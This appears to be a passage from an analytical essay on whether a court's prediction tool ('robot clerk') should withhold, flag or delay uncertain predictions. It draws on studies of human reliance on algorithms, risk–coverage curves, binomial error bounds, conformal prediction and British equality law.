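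Some evidence on which row is realistic comes from lay people predicting what defendants will do. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk posed by a defendant, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's. People made their estimate worse in 32% of those cases after seeing the algorithm's. When Noti and Chen ran the same procedure with new participants, people adopted the algorithm's exact figure in about 31% of the cases where it differed from theirs. The 32% and 31% measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people were not much better at resisting the algorithm when their own estimate was closer to the truth, which best matches the first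 row.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) replace a fixed chance of adopting the AI's prediction with a model in which a person adds the strength of the AI's evidence, discounted by some amount, to the strength of her own. A strong prediction therefore changes more minds than a weak one, and someone who is already sure rarely changes her mind. They fitted the model to an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

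This kind of distrust can be reasonable, because people can count the same facts twice, once in their own view and once in the program's, like the judge in the earlier example who becomes 94% sure. Kong and colleagues show that a more capable AI can then make people less accurate, if they already had enough of its evidence. For somebody who gives the AI full weight, this can happen when more than half of its evidence overlaps with hers. For somebody as distrustful as the people in the experiment, the threshold is about 86%. A robot clerk and a judge work from the same file, so the overlap is probably high, although the judge doesn't already know how her colleagues decided thousands of similar cases.

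Kong and colleagues recommend withholding a weak AI's advice, showing a moderately strong AI's advice, and letting a very strong AI decide alone. A robot clerk is designed never to decide alone. If anyone could identify the cases where the program would do better without the judge, this restriction would sacrifice some accuracy in them.

### Learning when advice helps

Noti and Chen's main proposal replaces the fixed threshold with a second model. The first model predicts the outcome. The second takes as input the case, the first model's prediction and the person's own initial prediction, and estimates which prediction is likely to be closer to the truth. The person sees the first model's prediction only if the second model favors it.

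They tested this on pretrial release, the decision that Kleinberg and colleagues studied in New York. The first model was a risk assessment from Green and Chen's experiment, trained on 47,141 defendants released in large American counties between 1990 and 2009. Of these defendants, 29.8% then missed court or were arrested again. Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about 500 defendants without any advice. They labeled each prediction by whether the first model had been more accurate than the person, as it was in a third of cases. These data show where people's unaided predictions go wrong but not how people respond to advice, so the second model doesn't solve the problem of judges following the wrong predictions.

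In the experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each predicted the risk for 50 defendants. Everyone first made a prediction alone, after seeing a short description of the defendant with details such as age, alleged offence and record. Noti and Chen randomly assigned participants to five groups that differed in when they saw the algorithm's figure. The linear score is 1 minus the gap between the final prediction and the outcome, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that gap, so higher is better for both.

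| When people saw the algorithm's figure | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| In a random selection of cases | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than they were | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 and 0.60. People who got the selected advice scored higher than the algorithm on one measure and lower on the other, even though they saw its figure in only 37% of cases. Showing the advice less often didn't help by itself, as the random group did no better than the group that always saw the advice. The last row relies on knowing what the defendant later did, so no one could use that method, but it shows how much the scores could rise with better selection.

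When people saw selected advice, they adopted it about 74% of the time, compared with 31% in the group that always saw advice. Part of the reason may be that the selected advice came with a message that the person's prediction was likely to have a high error, while the other group saw only a number. Scarcity also seems to matter, because within the random group, where everyone saw the same wording, people who happened to get less advice tended to follow it more. If that holds for judges, raising the threshold also raises w, so a court can't treat the two as independent.

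Whether selected advice is better also depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30% as high risk. By that measure, people with selected advice wrongly rated 23% of the harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 38% among people who always saw the algorithm's figure. But they missed 51% of the defendants who went on to violate their terms, compared with 42%. If 300 defendants in 1,000 would violate their terms, selected advice would lead to about 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more misses. It is then the better policy unless a miss is more than three or four times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say it is, and others would say that jailing a harmless person is worse.

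The method doesn't transfer easily to a robot clerk. It requires the judge's own decision first, so it saves none of the time that Ash wanted to save. It also requires knowing who was right, which nobody can check for most court decisions, so the second model could only learn when a judge is likely to depart from her colleagues. The participants also weren't judges. They worked from a few lines of text and could earn a bonus of at most three dollars for accuracy.

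### The disagreement left in close cases

Withholding the prediction in uncertain cases, which we have so far treated as the cautious choice, has a drawback that none of these formulas include. The close cases are also the ones in which the result depends most on which judge hears them.

If a share p of a court's judges would decide a case one way, two judges picked at random disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). The factor of 2 is there because either judge could be the one in the minority. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases. In 600 of them, 95% of the judges would decide the same way; in 250, 80% would; and in 150, 55% would. The table gives the expected number of cases in which two judges would disagree.

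| Cases | Share in the majority | Neither sees a prediction | One follows it, one doesn't see it | Both follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 57 | 30 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.80 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.55 | 74 | 68 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.75 excludes the last group. Those 150 cases are 15% of the caseload but account for 74 of the 211 expected disagreements, so about 35% of the disagreement would remain even if every judge followed every prediction. If the court will not accept lower accuracy to save time and uses a threshold of 0.85, the middle group is also excluded, and 73% of the disagreement would remain.

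Real judges won't follow every prediction. If each judge independently adopts half of the predictions she sees, the first two groups together still produce about 74 disagreements. Total disagreements fall from 211 to 148, and half of the remaining ones come from the 150 cases in which the court shows no prediction. Ash's proposal promised both more consistency and no predictions when the odds are near even, but withholding those predictions loses a good part of the added consistency.

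One reason to withhold the prediction anyway is that a narrow majority carries little weight. If 55% of colleagues would refuse an appeal, the odds of refusal are 11 to 9, and any new fact that is more than about 1.2 times as common among successful appeals as among refused ones is enough to reverse them. In the closest group in the table, following the prediction reduces a judge's disagreements with an unaided colleague only from 74 cases to 68. In the middle group, it reduces them from 80 to 50.

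So in the close cases, nearly all the gain in consistency comes from judges doing the same thing, and very little from their doing what colleagues think right. The court would also remove all 74 disagreements if it tossed one coin for each case and every judge obeyed it. People who care about equal treatment may still want that consistency. But a court that would be ashamed to make its judges agree by tossing a coin should hesitate to do so with a 55% prediction.

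The model may also be wrong about which side has the majority. If 55% of judges would refuse and the database holds 20 similar cases, there is about a 25% chance that those cases will include more successes than refusals. With 100 similar cases, the chance is still about 13%. If the true split is 80 to 20, this mistake is very unlikely even with 20 cases.

This objection is weaker than it looks, at least for someone who accepts the consensus standard, under which the right decision is the majority's. An unaided judge reaches that decision with probability p. If the prediction saves no time, the rule for advice is to show it whenever the model's chance of having picked the majority's side is greater than p. For the closest cases that chance only has to exceed 55%, and even 20 similar cases would usually be enough to achieve that. The consensus standard therefore does not support Ash's rule.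 It favours showing the majority view even when the majority is tiny, because a judge deciding alone is then almost as likely to end up in the minority as in the majority.

One could resist that conclusion by using Copus's degrees of error, which count a decision against a 55% majority as barely worse than a decision with it. On that measure, the 150 close cases account for only about a tenth of the improvement that the predictions could bring, so withholding predictions in those cases would lose little. One could also distrust the model. Its 55% may reflect a missing fact or too few cases, as well as a genuine split among judges, and then both p and the chance that the model has picked the correct side differ from what they appear to be.

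The best reason to withhold a prediction when judges are split seems to be that the split may mark an open legal question. If two readings of a regulation are both reasonable, judges who reach different results are doing their job, and their reasons give an appeal court arguments to choose between. A prediction that moved most judges to one side would settle the question without argument. If half the judges adopted it, a 55–45 split would become roughly 78–22, and an appeal court might never notice that the question was open.

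But many splits arise between judges who agree about the law and differ in how readily they believe claimants, or in how much pain they think a person should put up with before claiming a benefit. An appeal on a point of law won't fix this, so the claimant's result will still depend on which judge hears the case. Adding judges would barely help. If three judges heard each of the 150 close cases and voted independently, the majority view would win 57% of the time, compared with 55% for a single judge. Two such panels would disagree in about 73 cases, compared with 74 for two single judges.

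A court therefore has more reason to withhold a close prediction when its judges disagree about the law than when they differ in temperament. The probability doesn't distinguish between the two, so the court would have to read a sample of the close decisions to find out which it has. If the reasons rest on two readings of a rule, the court should withhold the prediction and the question should be decided on appeal. If the judges cite the same rule but differ in how strictly they apply it, the case for withholding the prediction is weak. A published guideline on how strictly to apply the rule may still be better than a prediction, because claimants could read it and argue with it.

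## Testing a threshold on past cases

To apply the rules for choosing a threshold, the court needs to know how often predictions are right at each level of confidence. A statistician can find this out by running the program on cases that judges decided without it and comparing each prediction with the decision. A prediction counts as an error if the judge decided against the outcome the program rated more likely.

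Even a perfect model of the typical judge would make this kind of error whenever the judge hearing a case held the minority view. A court that wants an error rate below 10% therefore limits the tool to cases where, on average, more than nine in ten judges would agree.

### Keeping the newest cases for the test

The statistician sorts the decided cases by date and trains the program on the oldest. She then divides the rest, still in date order, into three batches. She uses the first to correct the program's probabilities, the second to choose the threshold, and the most recent to check that threshold. She keeps the cases in date order because a court needs the program to work on cases that arrive after its training. Shuffling them would be simpler, but it would test the program on cases from the same period it learned from.

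In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained four fairly small language models on Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008 to 2013 to predict whether a court would grant a claim, refuse it or grant part of it. The models' macro-F1 scores were 11 to 27 points lower on decisions from 2022 onwards, after the full-scale invasion had brought martial law, than on decisions from the training period.

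One of the models fell from 67 to 47. Part of the drop came from the wartime cases being harder, since the same kind of model trained on wartime decisions scored only 60 on them. The other 13 points or so came from the age of the training data. Training two of the models further on newer decisions, in date order, raised their wartime scores by 17 and 19 points. Few courts go through a disruption like a war, so most will probably see slower drift, but a single new regulation could cause a similar drop in scores on one type of appeal.

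### Correcting the probabilities

Suppose that when the program gives an appeal a 0.9 chance of success, only 75% of such appeals succeed. The usual fix is *recalibration*, which adjusts the probabilities to fit the decisions in the first batch. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by the same number for every appeal. If that number is 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and a predicted 0.9 becomes 0.75. A predicted 0.8 becomes 0.67.

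Temperature scaling leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, and as Rabanser points out, calibration alone can't repair a wrong ranking.

The statistician should also check calibration separately among the covered cases, because the judge never sees the other probabilities. A program can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident above the threshold. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a second model to pick out cases whose probabilities are likely to be reliable, even if they are close to 0.5. On image and lung cancer data, this reduced calibration error among the selected cases by 18% to 25% compared with standard methods such as picking the most confident predictions. The method wouldn't suit Ash's rule, though, because it would show a judge a probability of 50% if that probability was likely to be reliable.

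### Plotting errors against coverage

The second batch has N cases. For a threshold t, let K be the number of cases with a confidence of at least t, and let M be the number of errors among those K cases. Then

coverage = K ÷ N

selective risk = M ÷ K

*Selective risk* is just the error rate among the covered cases. The statistician calculates both figures for a range of thresholds and plots one against the other, which gives a risk–coverage curve. These figures for 400 appeals are invented:

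| Threshold | Appeals covered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 100% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 54 | 75% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 200 | 24 | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 6 | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 14% |

Suppose the tribunal will accept an error rate of up to 12%. The last column gives it reason to reject thresholds of both 0.7 and 0.9, although 0.7 seems just good enough and 0.9 looks perfect.

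### How many cases a low error rate takes

The upper bound is the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If the true rate is b, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for b gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 25 cases and no errors, the bound is 11.3%. It takes 59 cases without an error to bring it just under 5%. When there have been k errors, the bound is the value of b at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this calculation to guarantee the error rate of programs that can abstain. Each error makes the same guarantee more expensive:

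| Errors found | Covered cases needed for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

In the tribunal's table, only the threshold of 0.8 has a bound below 12%. The threshold of 0.9 fails because 20 cases are too few to show much, however good the results. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific question answering, likewise finds that estimates of the error rate on answered questions become unstable when a system answers only a very small share of them.

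The statistician can't stop there, because the bound is valid only for a threshold chosen without looking at the results. If all five thresholds were too lenient, each would still have up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 25%. Testing only the chosen threshold on the last batch of cases avoids this problem. If 0.8 covers 115 of the new appeals, with seven errors, the bound is 11% and the threshold passes. With eight errors, it would fail. Trying 0.85 on the same appeals after a failure would again raise the chance that a lenient threshold passes by luck.

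A court with few cases may not be able to spare a last batch. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose and certify a threshold on the same cases. One way is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds, so that each of the five has to pass at 1%. In the table, 0.8 still narrowly passes. Another way is to fix the order in advance, starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure. Each threshold can then be tested at the full 5%. Starting at 0.9 would end the search immediately, but the tribunal could have ruled out that threshold before looking at any decisions, because it covers fewer than 24 appeals, which is too few to bring the bound down to 12% even with no errors.

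### Conformal prediction with two outcomes

Many researchers set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. It gives each case a set of outcomes that the program can't rule out, rather than a single prediction. When a case has two possible outcomes, the program makes a prediction if the set contains only one of them, and the judge decides alone if it contains both.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps. Suppose the court wants the sets to contain the actual decision 90% of the time and has 99 past appeals for the purpose:

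1. Give each past appeal a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the actual decision. Bad predictions get high scores.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new appeal, include every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3.

An appeal with a 0.9 chance of success gets a set containing only success. An appeal with a 0.6 chance gets a set containing both outcomes, because failure has a probability of 0.4. This is the same as treating chances of success from 0.3 to 0.7 as uncertain, except that the past cases determine those limits.

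The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new appeal is the same sort of case as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the program is. A bad program meets the guarantee by listing both outcomes for most cases, since a set with both always includes the correct one.

That makes the 90% easy to misread, because it isn't the accuracy of the predictions that a judge would see. All the errors fall on the other sets. (A set can also be empty, if the score in step 2 is below 0.5 and neither outcome is probable enough. An empty set always counts as an error, and the judge would decide those cases alone too.) Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the formula:

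error rate of one-outcome sets = (overall error rate − share of empty sets) ÷ share of one-outcome sets

The gap was large in a medical study, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026). The sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both answers. The errors, about 10% of all cases, therefore fell on the 27.3% of cases with a single answer. By the formula, about 37% of those answers were wrong.

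A court that wants to limit the error rate among covered cases needs a guarantee, such as the binomial bound. Newer work adapts conformal methods to the same purpose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for picking the lowest threshold that keeps errors among covered cases under a limit. Raising a threshold can remove more right predictions than wrong ones and increase the error rate, which makes the guarantee harder to prove. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) first select the confident cases and then build prediction sets only for those.

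### Averages, single cases and a changing caseload

The conformal guarantee is an average over all cases and over all the batches of past cases that the court might have used. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that an unusual batch could leave the sets wrong for nearly all future cases. The guarantee can also hold overall while failing badly for one group. The human rights court found a violation in 89.8% of Saka's cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would nearly meet a 90% guarantee while being wrong in every case where the court found no violation.

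A partial remedy is to run the procedure separately for each outcome, or for each large group of cases, if there are enough cases. This can't be extended to individual cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give an exact guarantee for a single case without making assumptions about the data. So a judge can't take a 90% guarantee as a 90% chance that the prediction is right for the claimant in front of her. Bex and Prakken argued something close to this on other grounds.

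The ranking argument also fails when new cases stop resembling the old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce this problem by giving recent cases more weight. This helps when cases change gradually, but it does little when a new regulation has just come into force. The binomial bound has the same weakness, so a court would have to repeat the test regularly and after any major change in the law.

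### Two tests on human rights cases

Santosh and colleagues ran what they believe was the first systematic study of selective prediction in law. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, training their models on those up to 2016 and testing them on those from 2017 to 2019. The models predicted which articles of the convention the court would find violated. For each version of the task, the researchers compared 80 combinations of language model, training method and measure of confidence.

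Santosh and colleagues summarised each risk–coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Monte Carlo dropout, the method of repeated predictions, reduced the area from 15.4 to 10.1 in one typical combination. The predictions stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from better selection of which ones to withhold. Penalising the model in training for being more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones also helped, but less for articles that the court rarely finds violated. They compared whole curves and did not pick a threshold or bound its error rate.

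Saka tested thresholds on 1,000 of the court's past cases, which the program sorted into those it would clear by itself and those it would send to a person. The program used the word-frequency model because the language models had scored only 200 cases. Saka recalibrated the scores, set a separate threshold for each outcome and required the upper bound on the error rate to stay below 5%. Saka then repeated the test on 200 random splits, each time choosing the thresholds on one half of the cases and testing them on the other.

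| | Tuned program | Ordinary conformal prediction | Always guessing "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases cleared | 14% | 29% | 100% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 96.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Wrongly cleared, as a share of all cases | 0.5% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Share of the program's errors sent to a person | 96.3% | 72.1% | None |

Ordinary conformal prediction did worse on the cases it selected than a constant guess does on all cases. It sent 71% of cases to a person and caught 72% of the errors, about as many as it would have caught by choosing cases at random. The target was 95%, as in the medical example, and it can be misread in the same way.

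The tuned program is an improvement, although the 96.3% figure makes it look better than it is. It sent 86% of cases to a person, and sending the same number at random would have caught about 86% of the errors. Nearly all the cases it cleared were probably predicted violations, since the other outcome is so rare. If so, guessing "violation" on those same cases would have been about as accurate. The program's contribution was choosing which cases to clear, which is useful but still leaves most cases to a person. Relaxing the target to 90% only raised the share cleared to about 20%.

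The guarantee failed for cases without a violation because there were too few of them. Their error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the splits, compared with 1.5% for violations. The full set has 102 cases without a violation, so each half has about 51, and even no errors in 51 cases gives an upper bound of 5.7% on the error rate. For 25 cases without an error, the formula gives a bound of 11.3%, but Saka puts it at 7% for about 25. Saka also puts the number of cases without a violation in each half at around 75, although half of 102 is 51.

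Splitting the cases into random halves also makes the test easier than real use. The cases used to choose the thresholds came from the same years as the cases used to check them, so the results don't show whether the error rate would have stayed low the following year.

In both studies, the program either decides a case or leaves it to a person. Nobody reviews the cases it clears, so Saka's 0.5% is the final error rate from automation. But a judge still decides the cases that a robot clerk covers. A court can use a risk–coverage curve to find q in the rule for advice, which is the accuracy of the predictions above a given threshold. It can't find w, the chance that the judge adopts them, from the curve or from any past cases decided without the tool.

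## Withholding an uncertain prediction, flagging it, or using it after the decision

How often a judge adopts a prediction depends partly on when and how the court shows it. Ash would withhold uncertain predictions. A court could instead show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, or have the judge record a provisional decision before she sees the prediction. It could also keep the prediction from her altogether and use it afterwards to pick out unusual decisions for review.

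### What silence tells the judge

When the program offers no prediction, a judge who knows how it works learns that it rates the case as close. With a threshold of 0.75, about 15 of the 30 benefit appeals in the uncertain band would succeed, so the judge can't infer from the missing prediction whether the appeal is more likely to succeed or fail.

With the earlier unequal thresholds, 0.8 for a success and 0.95 for a refusal, the program gives no prediction in 70 of the appeals. About 23 of those would succeed, so a judge who noticed the pattern could take a missing prediction to mean a two-in-three chance of refusal. Copus's Ninth Circuit model predicts only affirmances, at a threshold of 0.75, so a reversal would be more likely than usual when it gave no prediction.

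A tribunal could weaken the signal by also withholding some confident predictions at random. If it used a threshold of 0.75 and withheld 30 of the 70 confident predictions, half of the cases without a prediction would be clear-cut, but coverage would fall from 70% to 40%.

Researchers often estimate the benefit of withholding uncertain predictions by assuming that people then decide as they would without the program. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They recruited 198 people online to look at 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and judge whether each contained an animal. An AI had been unsure about all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right half the time. Each person saw 20 photographs with each kind of message. The last two figures below are approximate because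 they are calculated from the reported averages.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 58.4% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | 56–57% |
| The prediction and the message | About 59% |

Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder after seeing the message because they inferred that the photograph was difficult. The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to go wrong on the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its correct predictions changed few answers, while its wrong predictions could mislead more people. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on the photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. The researchers doubt these results would hold in other settings.

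Withholding predictions worked less well with doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath. A patient could have any combination of three conditions, each with its own treatment, and an AI scored each condition separately. On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right choice 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the AI withheld its predictions and a message said "the model defers to you", they were right 55% of the time. They also failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without the AI, and rated the cases as slightly harder.

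All of these clinicians had confirmed that a deferral wasn't an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or may have thought more readily of the conditions with visible scores. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small for us to be confident about that difference. The researchers also chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the correct diagnosis, so about 89% of the withheld ones were wrong. A program that has to use its own confidence scores would withhold many more correct predictions, which would reduce the advantage of withholding over showing everything.

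A benefit appeal with one yes-or-no outcome is more like the photographs, while an employment claim for both unfair dismissal and discrimination is more like the patients. If the program predicts that the dismissal claim will succeed but gives no prediction for the discrimination claim, the judge may give the discrimination claim too little thought. It may be safer to show predictions for all parts of a case or for none.

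### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call withholding "selective abstention" and compare it with "selective friction", in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction but an uncertain one carries a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain and rises to 1 when p is 0.5. The program withholds or flags a prediction when its entropy is at or above a threshold τ, which Sargeant and colleagues leave each user to choose. A τ of 0.81 gives the same uncertain band as a confidence threshold of 0.75. A τ of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds, because it would catch every prediction with a confidence below 0.89. Entropy is also the same for p and 1 − p, so a tribunal can't use a single τ to set different thresholds for successes and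 refusals.

They object to withholding mainly because it affects some groups more than others. A program tends to be less certain about people from groups with few or poor records, so those people more often get an unaided decision and miss the consistency that AI help gives everyone else. The paper's examples are consumer credit and predictions of reoffending, where women and ethnic minorities may be under-represented in the data.

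For a robot clerk, the effect depends on the court's usual outcome, because predictions based on little information tend toward it. In a tribunal that allows half of all appeals, predictions for members of a small group would often be near 0.5, so the judge would get no advice. In a tribunal that refuses 90%, the program would confidently predict refusal for them. It would neither withhold nor flag these predictions, so the judge would have no warning that it has little data on people like them. That seems worse, and a threshold on entropy does not prevent it.

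Sargeant and colleagues analyse both designs under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination statute. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. They think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination, because entropy depends on data quality and many other factors and is too loosely linked to any one characteristic.

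Indirect discrimination is the more serious risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Withholding predictions above τ is a neutral rule, and the disadvantage is being sent more often into a slower and less consistent process. An organisation could defend the rule as a way of preventing errors, but it would need evidence that people decide uncertain cases better without the prediction. It would also need to explain why it couldn't recalibrate the program, set separate thresholds for different groups, or use a flag.

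A flag is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker loses no information. It could still be unlawful if it led to biased overrides. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about a judge who sees an uncertain prediction in someone's favour and rejects it. They cite research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured people already advantaged. So they prefer the flag only on legal grounds, and say its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain. The photograph experiment gives some reason for doubt, since people did worse with the prediction and a warning than with the warning alone.

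The legal argument against withholding also seems weaker for a robot clerk than for a lender. Claimants are normally entitled to a judge's unaided decision, so it's hard to call receiving one a disadvantage. Some would be glad of it, particularly if the withheld prediction was a refusal.

Public authorities in Britain also have a duty to consider equality when they adopt such tools. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. The Equality Act exempts judicial functions from this duty and from its rules on public functions, so a judge's own use of a prediction may fall outside both. Buying the prediction software and setting its threshold are probably administrative acts, which the exemption would not cover.

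A flag also becomes less effective if judges see it too often. In the hundred appeals, a threshold of 0.75 would flag 30 predictions, and a threshold of 0.85 would flag 70. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required the same five written warnings with every COMPAS report, so judges can't use them to decide which reports to distrust.

### Labels, probabilities, past cases and reasons

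The program could show a prediction simply as "refuse", but the judge couldn't tell from that label whether the program's confidence was 76% or 99%. A fairly modest new fact could outweigh a prediction at 76%, but only a very telling one could outweigh a prediction at 99%.

A probability indicates how strong the prediction is, but Bondi and colleagues and Sargeant and colleagues both cite research showing that people have trouble interpreting probabilities. A track record might be clearer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests that an explanation could describe how an AI's recommendations relate to the truth, instead of how the AI reaches them. A robot clerk might say, "Of the last 100 appeals with a score like this, judges refused 80." This wording also makes clear that the figure describes what judges did, which may not be what they should have done.

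Judges are used to reasoning from past cases, but a list of similar ones wouldn't show them where the probability comes from. Copus notes that the "cases like this one" behind a prediction usually aren't a recognisable set, because the model also draws on other categories of case. A short list can also easily suggest the opposite of the overall pattern. If judges refuse 55% of a certain kind of appeal, five such appeals picked at random will include more successes than refusals about 41% of the time.

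Bex and Prakken would rather the program gave legal reasons. A decision predictor doesn't produce any, so a court would need a language model to write an argument for the predicted outcome, and the model could probably write a decent one for the opposite outcome too. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. A plain list of the facts the program used would be less persuasive and probably more useful, since the judge needs it to avoid counting a fact twice and could also use it to spot a mistake in the data.

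### Deciding before seeing the prediction

People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A court could try to reduce this by having the judge record a provisional decision before she sees the program's prediction. Researchers often use this sequence to study advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and gave a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows how often the advice changed someone's mind. A court that did the same would also have a record of its judges' unaided views, which is otherwise hard to get once a tool is in use.

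People may follow a recommendation more closely if they see it at the start than if they have already made a provisional judgment. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies that found this, one by Green and Chen and one by Fogliato and colleagues. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed an experiment of this kind and concluded that deciding first can improve people's reliance on an AI without necessarily helping them tell when the AI is likely to do better than they would.

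If that holds for judges, deciding first helps only when the judge is more accurate than the program. In the earlier example, a judge who is right in 85 cases out of 100 drops to 80 by adopting half the predictions of a program that is right in 75. If deciding first halves the share she adopts, she is right in 82 or 83. If instead she is right in 75 cases and the program in 85, adopting half the predictions raises her to 80, and deciding first would cut that to 77 or 78.

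Having the judge decide first also gives up most of the time savings that Ash wanted, and the court would have to settle who can see the provisional decision. A claimant would have an obvious complaint if they learned that the judge had meant to allow the appeal but changed the decision after the program predicted a refusal.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a variant in which people see advice only when it contradicts their first decision. In a pilot with ten students, nobody changed their mind when the advice agreed with them, so the researchers left out advice that agreed. This would shorten the process for a judge, but it causes a problem if the program also withholds uncertain predictions. When she sees no prediction, she can't tell whether it matched her decision or was too uncertain to show. She might assume it matched and wrongly count that as support.

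### Reviewing unusual decisions afterwards

Laqueur and Copus would not show the prediction to the first judge. After she decides, the program would compute a "degree of error", which is the gap between her decision (1 for a grant, 0 for a refusal) and the predicted probability of a grant. In their example, an asylum claim has a 0.95 predicted probability of being granted. If the judge grants asylum, the degree of error is 0.05, and there is little reason to review the case. If she refuses, the degree of error is 0.95, and the case goes near the top of the list for review.

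They tentatively suggest two cut-offs. An appeal court that decides the question afresh might give priority to decisions with a degree of error above 0.5. A court that defers to the first judge unless she was clearly wrong might use 0.8. In the hundred benefit appeals, if the program is well calibrated, the decisions against the likelier outcome would be roughly these:

| Predicted probability of success | Less likely decision | Expected number | Degree of error |
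|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Refused | 3 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | Refused | 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | Allowed | 9 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | Allowed | 8 | 0.80 |

A tribunal that reviewed every decision above 0.5 would review about 24. If it reviewed only those at 0.8 or higher, it would review 11, and a second judge picked at random would be expected to decide about nine of them differently. A robot clerk with a threshold of 0.75 would have to show 70 predictions to prevent the same 11 departures.

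That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of review. Judges are more likely to depart from a prediction when they know something it doesn't take into account, so the 11 decisions will include more than their share of unusual cases that the first judge got right. A second judge who sees the same facts would uphold those decisions. But the first judge may have given reasons by the time of the review, and the reviewer can check whether they explain the departure.

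Eight of the 11 are also appeals that the claimant won, so a tribunal that reopened every outlier would mostly be reopening successful appeals. If only people who lost could ask for a review, reviews would correct some unlucky refusals and leave the lucky wins in place, which would raise the overall success rate. Laqueur and Copus count both unlucky refusals and lucky wins as errors, but the public might accept second chances for refused asylum seekers and reject a program that picks out grants for reversal, or just as possibly accept the program and reject the second chances.

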